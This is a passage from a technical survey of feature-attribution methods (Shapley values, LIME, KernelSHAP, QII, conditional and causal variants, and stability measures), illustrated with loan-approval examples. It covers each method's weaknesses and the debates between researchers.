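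They then examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no inputs. In 62 per cent of the functions, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in at least one of the function's 16 cases, and in 1.9 per cent an irrelevant input ranked first in at least one case. Because a single case is enough for a function to count, these figures overstate how common the problem is for a single explanation. Across all cases, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one about 10 per cent of the time and ranked first 0.16 per cent of the time. Most of these functions also have little in common with a trained credit model. However, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can occur with any number of yes/no inputs, so it is not limited to small examples.

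One reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply because a score of zero for a decisive input would mislead people whatever the score was said to mean. The reply seems sound for irrelevant inputs with non-zero scores. The 1/8 for a high income clearly means that, compared with a random applicant, this person has one of the two things the lender requires. Whether that belongs in an explanation of a refusal depends on whether the applicant asks what set the application apart or what was enough to cause the refusal.

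A score of zero is harder to defend when the input is relevant. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with two yes/no inputs that returns 1 whenever the first input is 1. If the first input is 0, the model returns −1/2 or 3/2, depending on the second. When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, but its Shapley value is 0 and the second input's is 1/4. The first input raises the expected output by 1/4 when it is added first and lowers it by 1/4 when it is added second, so its effects cancel. A reader would be wrong to take this zero to mean "no influence", because the dummy axiom gives unused inputs a zero but doesn't prevent other inputs from scoring zero too. Reporting the marginal influences as well as their average would reveal the cancellation.

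The critics have extended these results to models with smooth outputs, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) adds a proof that an irrelevant input can have the largest score. Létoffé and colleagues quote defenders of SHAP who point to its use in significant discoveries and its more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Others suggest that experts in the field should check its results. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity cannot establish rigour and that checking by hand is error-prone for complex models.

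### The corrected scores

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. By 2025 the critics had narrowed the charge. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, blame the function whose total the Shapley value divides, not the way it divides it. They replace the average output with a test: a set of inputs is worth 1 if keeping their values guarantees the present output, and 0 if it doesn't. Irrelevant inputs then always score 0, and relevant ones never do. The lender's four kinds of applicant receive these scores:

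| Income | Debts | Output | Income's corrected score | Debts' corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | approve | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| high | high | refuse | 0 | 1 |
| low | low | refuse | 1 | 0 |
| low | high | refuse | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two middle rows are clearer than the ordinary Shapley values because they show the one input that was enough for the refusal. But the scores have no sign, so the first and last rows look the same although one applicant succeeded and the other failed. The scores also don't depend on how common a high income is. They apply to single outputs, whereas QII can also divide the gap between two groups among the inputs.

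Computing the scores requires proving that a set of inputs guarantees the output, which can be very slow for complex models. For those models, the critics' tool, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of cases, which weakens the guarantee considerably. If no other sampled case shares the applicant's values on a set of inputs, the set passes the test without any evidence that it determines the output.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked inputs under nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of agreement between 0 and 1 that gives more weight to the top of the list. Average agreement was 0.84 for a small dataset on iris flowers, 0.37 for the census income data and 0 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings have essentially no correlation, which overstates the disagreement on the smaller datasets but fits several of the larger ones. nuSHAP took 1.9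 seconds per case on the income data, compared with 3.4 for SHAP. The comparison shows that the choice of function can change which inputs come first, but it can't show which ranking explains better, because Létoffé and colleagues use their own scores as the standard.

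## How LIME's regression and Shapley values are related

For the applicant with a low income and high debts, LIME gives each input −0.417 and the Shapley version of QII gives each −0.125. Both methods use the same kind of table, with one row for each set of inputs the analyst could keep while replacing the rest, so n inputs make 2ⁿ rows. Each row records the model's output, or its average output if the replacements are random. If v(K) is the value recorded when the analyst keeps the set K, then QII's influence ι(S) is v(all inputs) minus v(all inputs except S).

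The methods differ in what they substitute for a replaced input, which determines the numbers in the table, and in how much weight they give each row. LIME reduces the table to one number per input by weighted regression. QII does so by averaging over orderings of the inputs, which is also a weighted regression.

### Equal weights give Banzhaf values

Hammer and Holzman proved in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (1992) that the Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the linear function that best fits a function of n yes/no variables when all 2ⁿ combinations of their values count equally.

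In the best fit, the surrogate's errors average to zero over the rows that keep input i and over the rows that replace it, because otherwise changing the constant or i's coefficient would reduce the squared error. The surrogate and the model therefore have the same mean in each half of the table. Both halves contain the same combinations of the other inputs, so the difference between the surrogate's two means is i's coefficient. This coefficient therefore equals the difference between the model's two means, which is i's marginal effect averaged over all sets of the other inputs. That average is, by definition, i's Banzhaf value.

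Circuit designers published an essentially equivalent result in the 1960s. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) treats the general regression as new and credits Hammer and Holzman only with a special case, yes/no games in which adding a member never changes a yes to a no, though their theorem covers any real-valued function. The practical contribution of *Kernel Banzhaf* is an algorithm that approximates the regression's solution from a small subset of the rows.

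A lender approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and also has either low debts or a guarantor. An analyst is explaining the approval of an applicant who meets all three conditions, and takes every replacement value from someone who meets none. Keeping the high income turns a refusal into an approval for three of the four combinations of the other two inputs, so its Banzhaf value is 3/4. Keeping the low debts does so only when the analyst also keeps the income and replaces the guarantor, so its value is 1/4, and the guarantor gets 1/4 for the same reason. The three values sum to 5/4, although keeping all three inputs raises the output by only 1, from 0 to 1.

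### KernelSHAP's weights give Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values. The method they built on the answer, KernelSHAP, drops LIME's complexity penalty and gives a row that keeps k of the n inputs the weight

π(k) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of size k. Charnes and colleagues had found an equivalent result in the 1980s, which Hammer and Holzman quote and which Lundberg and Lee discovered while preparing their paper.

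The formula divides by zero when k is 0 or n, so the weight of those two rows is infinite. Any error there would make the total error infinite, and the surrogate therefore has to match both rows exactly. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes this as two constraints:

- The constant equals v(no inputs), the output when the analyst replaces everything.
- The coefficients sum to v(all inputs) − v(no inputs), the difference that the explanation has to account for.

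With three inputs, the weight is 2/(3 · 1 · 2) = 1/3 for sets of one or two inputs, so the six middle rows count equally. Low debts and the guarantor are interchangeable, so they have the same coefficient, b. The first constraint sets the constant to 0, and the second sets the coefficient of income to 1 − 2b, which leaves only b to find.

| Inputs kept | Model | KernelSHAP surrogate | The same at b = 1/6 | Equal-weight surrogate |
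|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| income | 0 | 1 − 2b | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| debts | 0 | b | 1/6 | 0 |
| guarantor | 0 | b | 1/6 | 0 |
| income, debts | 1 | 1 − b | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| income, guarantor | 1 | 1 − b | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| debts, guarantor | 0 | 2b | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The squared errors add up to (1 − 2b)² + 4b² + (2b)² = 1 − 4b + 12b². This is smallest at b = 1/6, so the coefficients are 2/3 for income and 1/6 for each of the others, which sum to 1. Averaging over orders gives the same result. If the analyst starts from the person who meets no condition and restores the applicant's values in random order, restoring the income completes the approval in the four of six orders where income doesn't come first.

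The constraints make the fit worse overall. Over all eight rows, the squared errors add up to 2/3 for the KernelSHAP surrogate and 1/2 for the equal-weight one.

Each Shapley value here is 1/12 below the corresponding Banzhaf value. Hammer and Holzman show that forcing an equal-weight fit to match both end rows always shifts every coefficient by the same amount. With three inputs, the forced fit gives the Shapley values, but this no longer holds with four. If the form also has a fourth field that the lender ignores, the forced equal-weight fit gives it −1/16. KernelSHAP gives it 0 because its weights, which are equal with three inputs, become 1/4 for sets of one or three inputs and 1/8 for sets of two.

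With twenty inputs, the regression has more than a million rows, so KernelSHAP usually samples them. According to *RelShap* (2026), KernelSHAP divides a limited number of model runs among the set sizes in line with the kernel, running the model on every set of a given size if there are enough runs and on randomly drawn sets otherwise. QII's sampling produces a separate estimate for each input, whereas in a regression every model run helps to estimate all the coefficients. Lundberg and Lee report that KernelSHAP therefore needs fewer runs for similar accuracy.

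### Several required patches

The equal-weight result explains a pattern in LIME's output for images. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a model that returns 1 if every pixel in a certain shape in a handwritten digit is lit. If the shape covers p patches, all of which LIME can switch off, each patch gets a coefficient of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ at a large kernel width. Hammer and Holzman derive the same number for any rule that requires p conditions. Each condition affects the result only if the other p − 1 are met, which happens in one out of 2ᵖ⁻¹ combinations. By contrast, the Shapley value of each patch is 1/p.

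Garreau and Mardaoui say this divides importance evenly among the patches. That is accurate for two patches, which get 1/2 each, but five patches get 1/16 each, which adds up to only 5/16. The coefficients therefore depend on how finely the software cuts up the image. If even a sliver of the shape falls in a second patch, the first patch's coefficient is halved.

### One keep probability or all of them

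LIME's default settings for tables give sets unequal weights, because each changed input multiplies a sample's weight by the same factor. Marichal and Mathonet (2010) cover this case in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*. If the weights are the probabilities of drawing each set by independent coin tosses that keep or replace each input, the regression coefficients are weighted Banzhaf values. An input's weighted Banzhaf value is its average marginal effect when the other inputs follow those coin tosses. A keep probability of 1/2 gives the ordinary Banzhaf value.

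LIME's keep probability is 58 per cent for the refused applicant and 26 per cent for the earlier case of ten inputs with four ranges each. LIME for tables therefore often differs noticeably from the ordinary Banzhaf value. For images, each patch has an even chance of keeping its pixels, so a very wide kernel leads to the ordinary value. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) confirms numerically that the difference between the two approaches zero as the kernel widens.

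Marichal and Mathonet also interpret the Shapley value as a kind of centre of mass of the weighted Banzhaf values, namely their average over all keep probabilities from 0 to 1. In the guarantor example, the coefficient of income at keep probability q is 1 − (1 − q)² and that of low debts is q(1 − q). At q = 1/2 these are 3/4 and 1/4, and their averages over all q are the Shapley values, 2/3 and 1/6.

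When q is close to 1, almost every comparison leaves the other inputs unchanged, and the coefficients approach 1, 0 and 0. These are the effects of replacing one input at a time. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists these effects, along with Banzhaf and Shapley values, among the results LIME's regression can produce with a suitable kernel.

### Where −0.417 and −0.125 come from

In the running example, LIME and QII fill in three of the four rows identically. The model refuses the applicant if the analyst keeps both inputs or either one. When LIME replaces both, it always puts in the opposite values, a high income and low debts, and the model approves. When QII replaces both, its random draws often return a low income or high debts again, so the average output is only 1/4. Combining each way of filling in the table with each set of weights separates the two causes:

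| | Replacement always differs, as in LIME | Replacement drawn from all applicants, as in QII |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's default weights | −0.417 | −0.104 |
| KernelSHAP's weights | −0.500 | −0.125 |

The replacement values change the result by a factor of four, while the weights change it by only about a sixth. If the analyst runs QII with an approved applicant as the reference, the last row of its table also becomes 1, and the Shapley values become −0.500.

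The ratio between LIME's numbers and QII's varies between models. For the lender that looks only at income, LIME gives the applicant's low income −1 and QII gives it −1/2, so the ratio is two. The ratio is larger for the original lender because the output changes only if both random draws return a different value.

Ranges add a further difference. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that KernelSHAP, unlike LIME for tables, does not divide inputs into ranges. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee give the Shapley value as the slope times the difference between the applicant's value and the mean. The earlier income ranges have an overall mean of 34,250, and the model adds 0.01 to the score per thousand:

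| Applicant's income | LIME | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | −0.123 | −0.053 |
| 31,000 | +0.037 | −0.033 |

Both applicants earn less than average, so the Shapley values are negative for both, whereas LIME's sign changes at the boundary between the ranges.

### What each method gives up

LIME's coefficients need not sum to the difference in the model's output. For the refused applicant they sum to −0.835, although the output differs by −1 between the applicant and the profile with both inputs changed. Lundberg and Lee say that LIME's heuristic choices violate the requirement that the coefficients sum to this difference, or consistency (their version of Young's monotonicity axiom), or both. Leaving aside feature selection and the ridge penalty, LIME on tables violates only the sum requirement. It satisfies consistency because each coefficient is an average of marginal effects with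 fixed positive weights, so the coefficient cannot fall when all those effects rise.

KernelSHAP gives up the preference for samples close to the case. These are the weights of a single row when there are ten inputs:

| Inputs kept | LIME, default width | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.100 |

KernelSHAP gives a row that replaces nine of the applicant's ten values as much weight as a row that replaces one. This weighting makes sense for dividing up the difference between the applicant and the reference, since both matter equally in that comparison. It is unsuitable for describing how the model treats similar applicants.

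KernelSHAP has no setting comparable to LIME's kernel width. For tables, this loses little locality unless the user narrows LIME's kernel, because LIME isn't very local at its default width. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) calculates the effect of narrowing the kernel for images when distance is the number of changed patches. The probability of keeping a patch is then 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), which is 73 per cent at a kernel width σ of 1 and 98 per cent at 0.5.

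Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy sorts attribution methods by the assumption that matters most. It lists KernelSHAP under the value function, the choice of what it means for an input to be absent, and LIME under the perturbation distribution, the choice of which neighbourhood counts as local. This fits what each method was designed for, but LIME also requires a choice about what absence means, and in the running example that choice affects LIME's number much more than its kernel does. Sarpong and Commey's description of QII is more helpful here. They credit it with separating the question about influence from the procedure that estimates the answer. By that distinction, KernelSHAP and QII's random orders are two procedures for estimating the same Shapley values, provided that both draw replacements in the same way.

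## Correlated inputs and unrealistic samples

In the running example, income and debts are independent, so any value of one can occur with any value of the other. Real inputs are usually correlated, and both LIME and QII ignore these correlations when they replace a value. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that LIME's samples for tabular data do not preserve any correlation in the data. QII's replacement values are consistent with each other but may be inconsistent with the inputs that are not replaced.

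### Applicants who could not exist

Suppose a lender's form asks for age and years in work. The quartiles are 30, 42 and 55 for age and 8, 20 and 33 for years in work, and nobody starts work before age 15. Each of the 16 combinations of ranges makes up a sixteenth of LIME's perturbed samples. Three combinations, which make up almost a fifth of the samples, are impossible: people under 30 with 20 to 33 years of work, people under 30 with more than 33, and people between 30 and 42 with more than 33.

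QII has the same problem when the analyst replaces only one of the two inputs. For a 25-year-old applicant, half of the random draws for years in work are above 20, which conflicts with the applicant's age. If the analyst replaces age as well, both values come from the same real person, so they no longer conflict.

When one input is calculated from others, replacing it alone almost always produces an impossible combination. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model whose third input is the product of the first two. A debt-to-income ratio on a loan application has the same problem.

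The model still returns a score for an impossible applicant, but its training data contained nobody similar, so the score may be arbitrary. Two models that agree on every real applicant can disagree on the impossible ones and so receive different explanations. Kumar and colleagues add that a developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real people but behaves differently on artificial samples.

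### Replacements that fit the remaining inputs

The alternative is conditional replacement, which draws new values only from cases that share the values of the inputs kept. A 25-year-old's years in work would then come from other 25-year-olds. If the analyst keeps the set K, the two approaches record these values:

- independent replacement: v(K) = E[f(x_K, X_rest)]
- conditional replacement: v(K) = E[f(X) | X_K = x_K]

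They agree when the inputs are independent. Janzing and colleagues use a model that ignores one of two correlated inputs to show how they differ. The lender that looks only at income is an example. It also asks whether applicants own a home, but its model ignores the answer. Half of all applicants have a high income. Of these, 80 per cent own a home, compared with 20 per cent of those with a low income. The applicant has a low income and rents.

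| Inputs kept | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| income | 0 | 0 |
| home | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| both | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value of income** | **−0.50** | **−0.35** |
| **Shapley value of home** | **0** | **−0.15** |

The recorded values differ only in the third row. Independent draws give the renter a high income half the time, but only 20 per cent of real renters have one. The home field therefore gets −0.15, although changing it never changes this model's output. In Janzing and colleagues' version, the two inputs always match, and each would get −0.25 here.

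A second applicant has the same low income and owns a home. Conditional replacement gives this applicant −0.65 for income and +0.15 for home ownership. The model gives both applicants the same output, but their explanations differ. This doesn't formally break the dummy axiom, which applies to the values in the table, not to the model.

### The case for independent replacement

Datta and colleagues break correlations deliberately so that an analyst can tell whether the moving company's software uses gender or lifting ability. Janzing and colleagues defend this choice in causal terms. Renting is evidence of a low income, but typing "rents" into the home field doesn't change the income field. An explanation of what the program does should therefore leave the distribution of the other inputs unchanged.

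Janzing and colleagues direct this argument at SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditional expectations, but approximated those expectations with independent draws because they are hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and the definition wrong, so they consider it a mistake to try to bring the approximation closer to the definition.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and calls conditional replacement fundamentally flawed. The example illustrates his argument. Suppose that a cause receives credit before its effect. If home ownership determined income, home ownership would get 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.30 and income the remaining −0.20. If income determined home ownership, income would get −0.50 and home ownership 0. Averaging the two cases gives −0.35 for income and −0.15 for home ownership, which is exactly the conditional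 result. According to Rozenfeld, conditional replacement thus treats a correlation as causation in both directions at once.

The calculation is correct, but it is an objection to conditional values only if someone interprets them as causal effects. They can also describe how learning an input changes the expected output. Learning that an applicant rents lowers the expected approval rate from 0.5 to 0.2, and the home field receives half of that drop because it comes first in half of the orders.

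### The case against it

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue that independent draws can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. In one simulation, with three normally distributed inputs and a linear model, KernelSHAP was less accurate than every alternative they tried once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They measured accuracy as closeness to the conditional Shapley values, so the simulation shows that independent draws estimate those values badly, but not that explanations should use those values.

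Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) ran a more persuasive test in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, because the way they built the data determines the right answer. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 inputs each. In an ordinary case, all 20 inputs are noisy readings of one hidden value, which is 0 or 1. In the 1 per cent of cases that are outliers, the first five inputs are readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector identified every case correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give the first five inputs the five largest Shapley values.

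With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at low noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. Far fewer failed with conditional replacement. Under independent replacement, half of the replacement cases have the opposite hidden value, so mixing their inputs with those of the case being explained creates new outliers. The calculation then compares an outlier mostly with other outliers.

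Frye and colleagues also trained a neural network on the census income data and then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of people. Averaged over the data, the independent Shapley value of sex was zero for the adjusted network, but the conditional values were similar for both networks. Frye and colleagues conclude that independent replacement can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive trait.

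This experiment supports both sides. If the adjusted network no longer reacts to the sex field, zero is the correct measure of its use of that field. But its predictions are still nearly as biased as before, and an auditor who looked only at that number would miss this. The gap version of QII can find the inputs responsible. Conditional values show the remaining association immediately, but they don't distinguish a network that uses the sex field from one that infers sex from other inputs.

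For a model that predicts well, conditional values also show which inputs carry information about the outcome. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether a person had used LSD, given ten yes/no inputs about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the inputs and used the Shapley formula to divide the gains in accuracy among the inputs. The results agreed with the conditional values of the original forest.

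### What conditional draws cost

An applicant's exact combination of kept values may occur nowhere else in the data, so the analyst has to model how the inputs depend on one another. With d inputs there are 2ᵈ sets to condition on. Aas and colleagues propose three ways to do this:

- Fit a multivariate normal distribution to the data. A simple formula then gives the distribution of any inputs, given the others.
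- Keep each input's own distribution and use the normal distribution only for the dependence between inputs, a construction known as a Gaussian copula.
- Weight real cases by how close they are to the applicant on the kept inputs, and average the model's outputs with the replaced values from those cases.

The third approach works well if the analyst keeps no more than about three inputs. The other two do better with larger sets, so Aas and colleagues also combine the approaches. Frye and colleagues train either a generative model that produces the missing values or a second model that predicts v(K) directly. They found the direct version more accurate and stable but less flexible. Either way, the explanation depends on an additional model, and the reader can't tell that model's mistakes from properties of the model being explained.

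Kumar and colleagues show that redundant inputs cause problems even if the distributions are known exactly. Suppose the lender records home ownership in two columns and the model ignores both. Each column now gets an influence of −0.10, and income's influence shrinks from −0.35 to −0.30, although no decision has changed. Independent replacement still gives income −0.50 and each column 0.

They call the choice between the two approaches a catch-22, which is fair if a single number has to serve every purpose. But the two approaches have different kinds of problems. Independent replacement measures the model's use of an input, though sometimes on applicants for whom the model's output is meaningless. Conditional replacement keeps the applicants plausible, but the result is partly a measure of the population instead of the model.

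### Causal Shapley values

A third approach adds knowledge of what causes what. *Causal Shapley Values* defines v(K) as the model's expected output if someone set the kept features to their values in the real world and everything affected by those features changed too. The renter's result then depends on the causal diagram:

| Assumed relation | Income | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Income affects home ownership | −0.50 | 0 |
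| Family wealth affects both | −0.50 | 0 |
| Home ownership affects income | −0.35 | −0.15 |
| Each affects the other | −0.35 | −0.15 |

All four diagrams are compatible with the same data, so the analyst must choose between them on other grounds. The method also divides each share into a direct effect and an indirect effect through other inputs. In the last two rows, the −0.15 for the home is entirely indirect, which shows that the model ignores the home field itself.

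The paper's main example is a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Independent Shapley values are almost the same for the two days and attribute the predictions mainly to temperature. Causal values also attribute part of each prediction to the season, which affects the weather, and so reflect that 13 degrees is mild for December and cool for early October.

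The analyst doesn't need a complete diagram. In this example, the analyst only had to put the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather, and state whether the inputs within each group share a common cause or influence each other. Sampling from conditional distributions can still take considerably more computation than drawing the inputs independently.

A related version credits an indirect effect entirely to its root cause, so it divides the result by causal order instead of averaging over all orders. This can be unstable. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent 0/1 inputs is 1. Averaging over all orders gives each input 1/4 when the output is 1. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, their shares become 0 and 1/2, even though neither affects the other.

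Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a serious limitation of the root-cause version. Rozenfeld replies that omitting the diagram only replaces stated assumptions with hidden ones. He is right about explanations that make claims about the world, but an audit of a program needs no such assumptions.

### Realistic samples for LIME

The analyst can also avoid impossible applicants in LIME by fitting the surrogate to real cases near the applicant, or to artificial cases from a generator trained on the data. This removes many meaningless queries, but it changes what the coefficients measure.

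For the lender that looks only at income, the change does no harm. Some real applicants with low incomes own homes and some with high incomes rent, so the regression can separate the two inputs, giving low income a weight of −1 and renting a weight of 0. If the two inputs always matched, their columns would be identical, and the ridge penalty in LIME's code would split the −1 equally between them. If they almost always matched, the result would depend on the few samples in which they differed.

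The surrogate can also be badly wrong when its form doesn't suit the model. Suppose the original lender, which requires a high income and low debts, gives a premium card to exactly the people who meet both conditions, and its model ignores the card. Adding separate effects for income and debts can't reproduce the rule, but the card field matches it perfectly. A regression on real applicants therefore gives −1 to having no card and 0 to both income and debts, whereas default LIME would give the card 0.

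A generator of realistic samples takes time and data to train. An unusual applicant may have few real neighbours, and narrowing the sample to them makes the comparison more local but the coefficients less reliable.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, avoid artificial samples. Their method, R-LOCO, trains one predictive model on all the inputs and, for each input, another model without it. It measures how much the prediction for each real case worsens when an input is removed, then groups cases with similar results and uses each group's average as the explanation for its members. One drawback is that the method needs an additional model for every input. Correlation also causes problems, because if two inputs are duplicates, removing either one doesn't worsen the predictions, so both can appear unimportant.

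Realistic samples would not solve every problem. Suppose a model scores applicants under 30 by income and debts, and older ones by savings and length of residence. Even if all the inputs are independent, a 25-year-old's savings normally receive a nonzero Shapley value, because replacing the age sometimes makes the model use the formula for older applicants. If 60 per cent of applicants are 30 or older, the Shapley value of savings is 0.3 times their slope in that formula times the difference between the applicant's savings and the average. LIME can make the same kind of attribution.

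Amoukou and Brunel regard these savings as irrelevant to the prediction. They are right if the applicant's age stays fixed, but a comparison with all applicants includes people whose savings affect the prediction. Restricting the reference distribution to applicants under 30 would reduce the value attributed to savings to 0.

### Which replacement for which question

Rozenfeld reports a proposal to choose the replacement method by purpose, using independent replacement to be "true to the model" and conditional replacement to be "true to the data". This seems the most sensible answer to the dispute, although neither choice covers advice to the applicant.

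Independent replacement is the better starting point for auditing what a model uses, because an input the model ignores gets a score of zero. The auditor should also count how many altered cases are impossible and check whether they account for the result. Inputs that constrain each other, such as age and years in work, can be replaced together as one group. This prevents impossible combinations among them but doesn't show each input's separate share. Aas and colleagues suggest grouping dependent inputs after the calculation instead, by adding up their Shapley values.

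Conditional replacement is better for describing how a case typically stands in the population. For the renter, it measures how much knowing about the home changes the expected result. A lender should not present that −0.15 as a reason for its model's output.

Causal Shapley values come closest to supporting advice because they include each input's effects on other inputs, but they divide the present result among the inputs and don't compare possible actions. If buying a home left the applicant's income unchanged, this lender would still refuse the loan.

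## Why LIME explanations vary, and the proposed repairs

Even after an analyst has decided how to replace inputs, LIME can give two different explanations of the same refusal. Any of four things may have changed between them:

- the random seed, which determines the perturbed samples that LIME draws
- the settings, such as the kernel width, the ranges or the colour that replaces an image patch
- the case, for example because the applicant rounded an income differently
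- the model, because the lender retrained it on newer data

Studies of stability group these causes differently. *ABLE* (2025), which proposes another way to build local models, treats changing the random seed and adding slight noise to the case as tests of the same property. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses "stability" for agreement between random samples and "regularity" for agreement between neighbouring cases. Separating the two is more helpful, because only some of this variation comes from LIME itself.

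### Defects of the explainer and changes in the model

Variation from the seed is always a defect of the explainer, since neither the applicant nor the model has changed. This variation is small for the refused applicant with a low income and high debts. With 5,000 samples, the income coefficient of −0.417 has a standard error of about 0.007, so two runs typically differ by about 0.01. But the coefficients of income and debts converge to the same value as the number of samples grows, so which of them ranks first in any one run is random, however many samples LIME draws.

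Explanations that use different settings measure different things, as the comparison of kernel widths showed, so it is a mistake to present one without its settings. Tan and colleagues compared six ways to replace a missing image patch: five plain colours and the patch's own mean colour. Even with more than 2,000 samples, explanations using two different replacements ranked the same patch as most important less than 70 per cent of the time, although sampling noise may account for part of the disagreement.

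When a small change to the case changes the explanation, it is harder to tell whether LIME is at fault. In the earlier linear example, LIME's income coefficient turns positive once income passes 30,000. If an applicant earns 29,000 and the recorded income has random errors of about 3 per cent, one record in eight crosses that boundary and reverses the sign. The model's score barely changes, so the reversal comes from LIME's income ranges. But if an applicant with a high income pays off enough debt to count as a low debtor, the original lender's refusal becomes an approval, and an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong.

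Retraining can also change an explanation because the new model uses different features. Suppose again that a premium card goes to exactly the people with a high income and low debts. One version of the lender's model may use income and debts, while the next, trained on slightly different data, uses only the card. Both versions make the same decision about every real applicant. LIME correctly gives the card no influence on the first model and all the influence on the second. A repair that removed this difference would hide a real change in the model.

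### Measures of agreement

The simplest measures compare lists of top inputs. The Jaccard overlap, also used to compare LIME with integrated gradients, is the share of all listed inputs that appear on both lists. If each list has 20 inputs, an overlap below 0.4 means that they share 11 or fewer. The measure ignores the order within each list and the size of the coefficients. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) instead uses the average rank correlation between pairs of runs, which reflects the whole order. The paper keeps the division of the image into patches fixed so that both rankings cover the same patches.

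Visani, Bagli and colleagues propose two indices in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2022), both on a scale from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected inputs that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index measures how often a coefficient's confidence intervals from two runs overlap.

The refused applicant shows why both indices are useful. If LIME may select only one input, it picks income in half of the runs and debts in the other half by chance, so the first index is about 50. The second index is close to 100 because the coefficients hardly vary. Together, the indices show that two inputs with precisely estimated coefficients are tied, which would look like a failure from the first index alone.

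*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) estimates the distribution of each input's scores from 50 runs on the same case. These distributions help identify ties, because two inputs whose scores overlap heavily have no reliable order.

To measure sensitivity to the case, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a local Lipschitz estimate. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, write it as

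L(x) = max over nearby cases x′ of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where φ(x) is the list of attributions for case x and the double bars denote the length of a difference. The estimate is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the case. Between incomes of 29,000 and 31,000, LIME's coefficient changes by 0.16, or 0.08 per thousand. Between 29,999 and 30,001, the same jump amounts to 80 per thousand. Within a range, the ratio is 0 apart from sampling noise. The result therefore depends heavily on which nearby cases the analyst tries.

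Văduva and colleagues prefer an average to a maximum. Their score divides the average change in the explanation by the explanation's original size and subtracts the result from 1. Inputs that rank higher in the original explanation count for more. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means the average change is at least as large as the original explanation.

The choice of measure matters in practice. They applied both measures to SHAP values for four types of tree model, after converting the Lipschitz estimate to a scale on which 1 is also best. The SHAP values for a model built with CatBoost, a program for boosted trees, scored 0.924 on their measure but only 0.307 on the Lipschitz one. They attribute such gaps to low-ranked inputs whose values fluctuate a lot. Those inputs matter to an auditor who wants the complete attribution, but not to someone who reads only the first three reasons.

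### How much explanations vary in practice

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one breast cancer prediction from a random forest of 500 trees. Each run drew 1,000 samples and used Lasso to select five inputs. Only three inputs appeared consistently, and even their order varied. The experiment covers a single case, but only the random seed changed between runs, so it accounts for the differences. Lasso probably adds to the problem, since it tends to select some irrelevant inputs early, and which ones it selects depends on the sample.

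The results for images are less consistent. Tan and colleagues show one photograph for which two seeds gave an overlap below 0.4, even with 16,384 samples per run. They also tested 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with ten seeds each. At a kernel width of 0.25 and with more than 2,000 samples, the average overlap between the top 20 patches from different seeds was about 0.4.

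*Inpainting Insights* (2026) also used 100 images, with ten runs each and fixed patches, and found much better agreement. LIME's average Kendall's W was 0.889, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Two variants that fill missing patches with generated image content scored 0.852 and 0.723, so more realistic samples did not make the explanations more repeatable.

The two studies' results differ partly because they use different measures. *Inpainting Insights* ranks only the ten patches with the largest average coefficients, which leaves out many weak patches whose ranks change easily. A list of 20 includes more of them. The settings in Tan and colleagues' experiments probably explain even more of the difference.

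For tables, Văduva and colleagues added random errors of about 3 per cent to the numerical inputs of 100 cases from each of three datasets, with 20 altered copies per case. These are the scores for the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 loan applicants:

| Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.791 | 0.973 |
| CatBoost | 0.713 | 0.969 |
| XGBoost | 0.654 | 0.894 |
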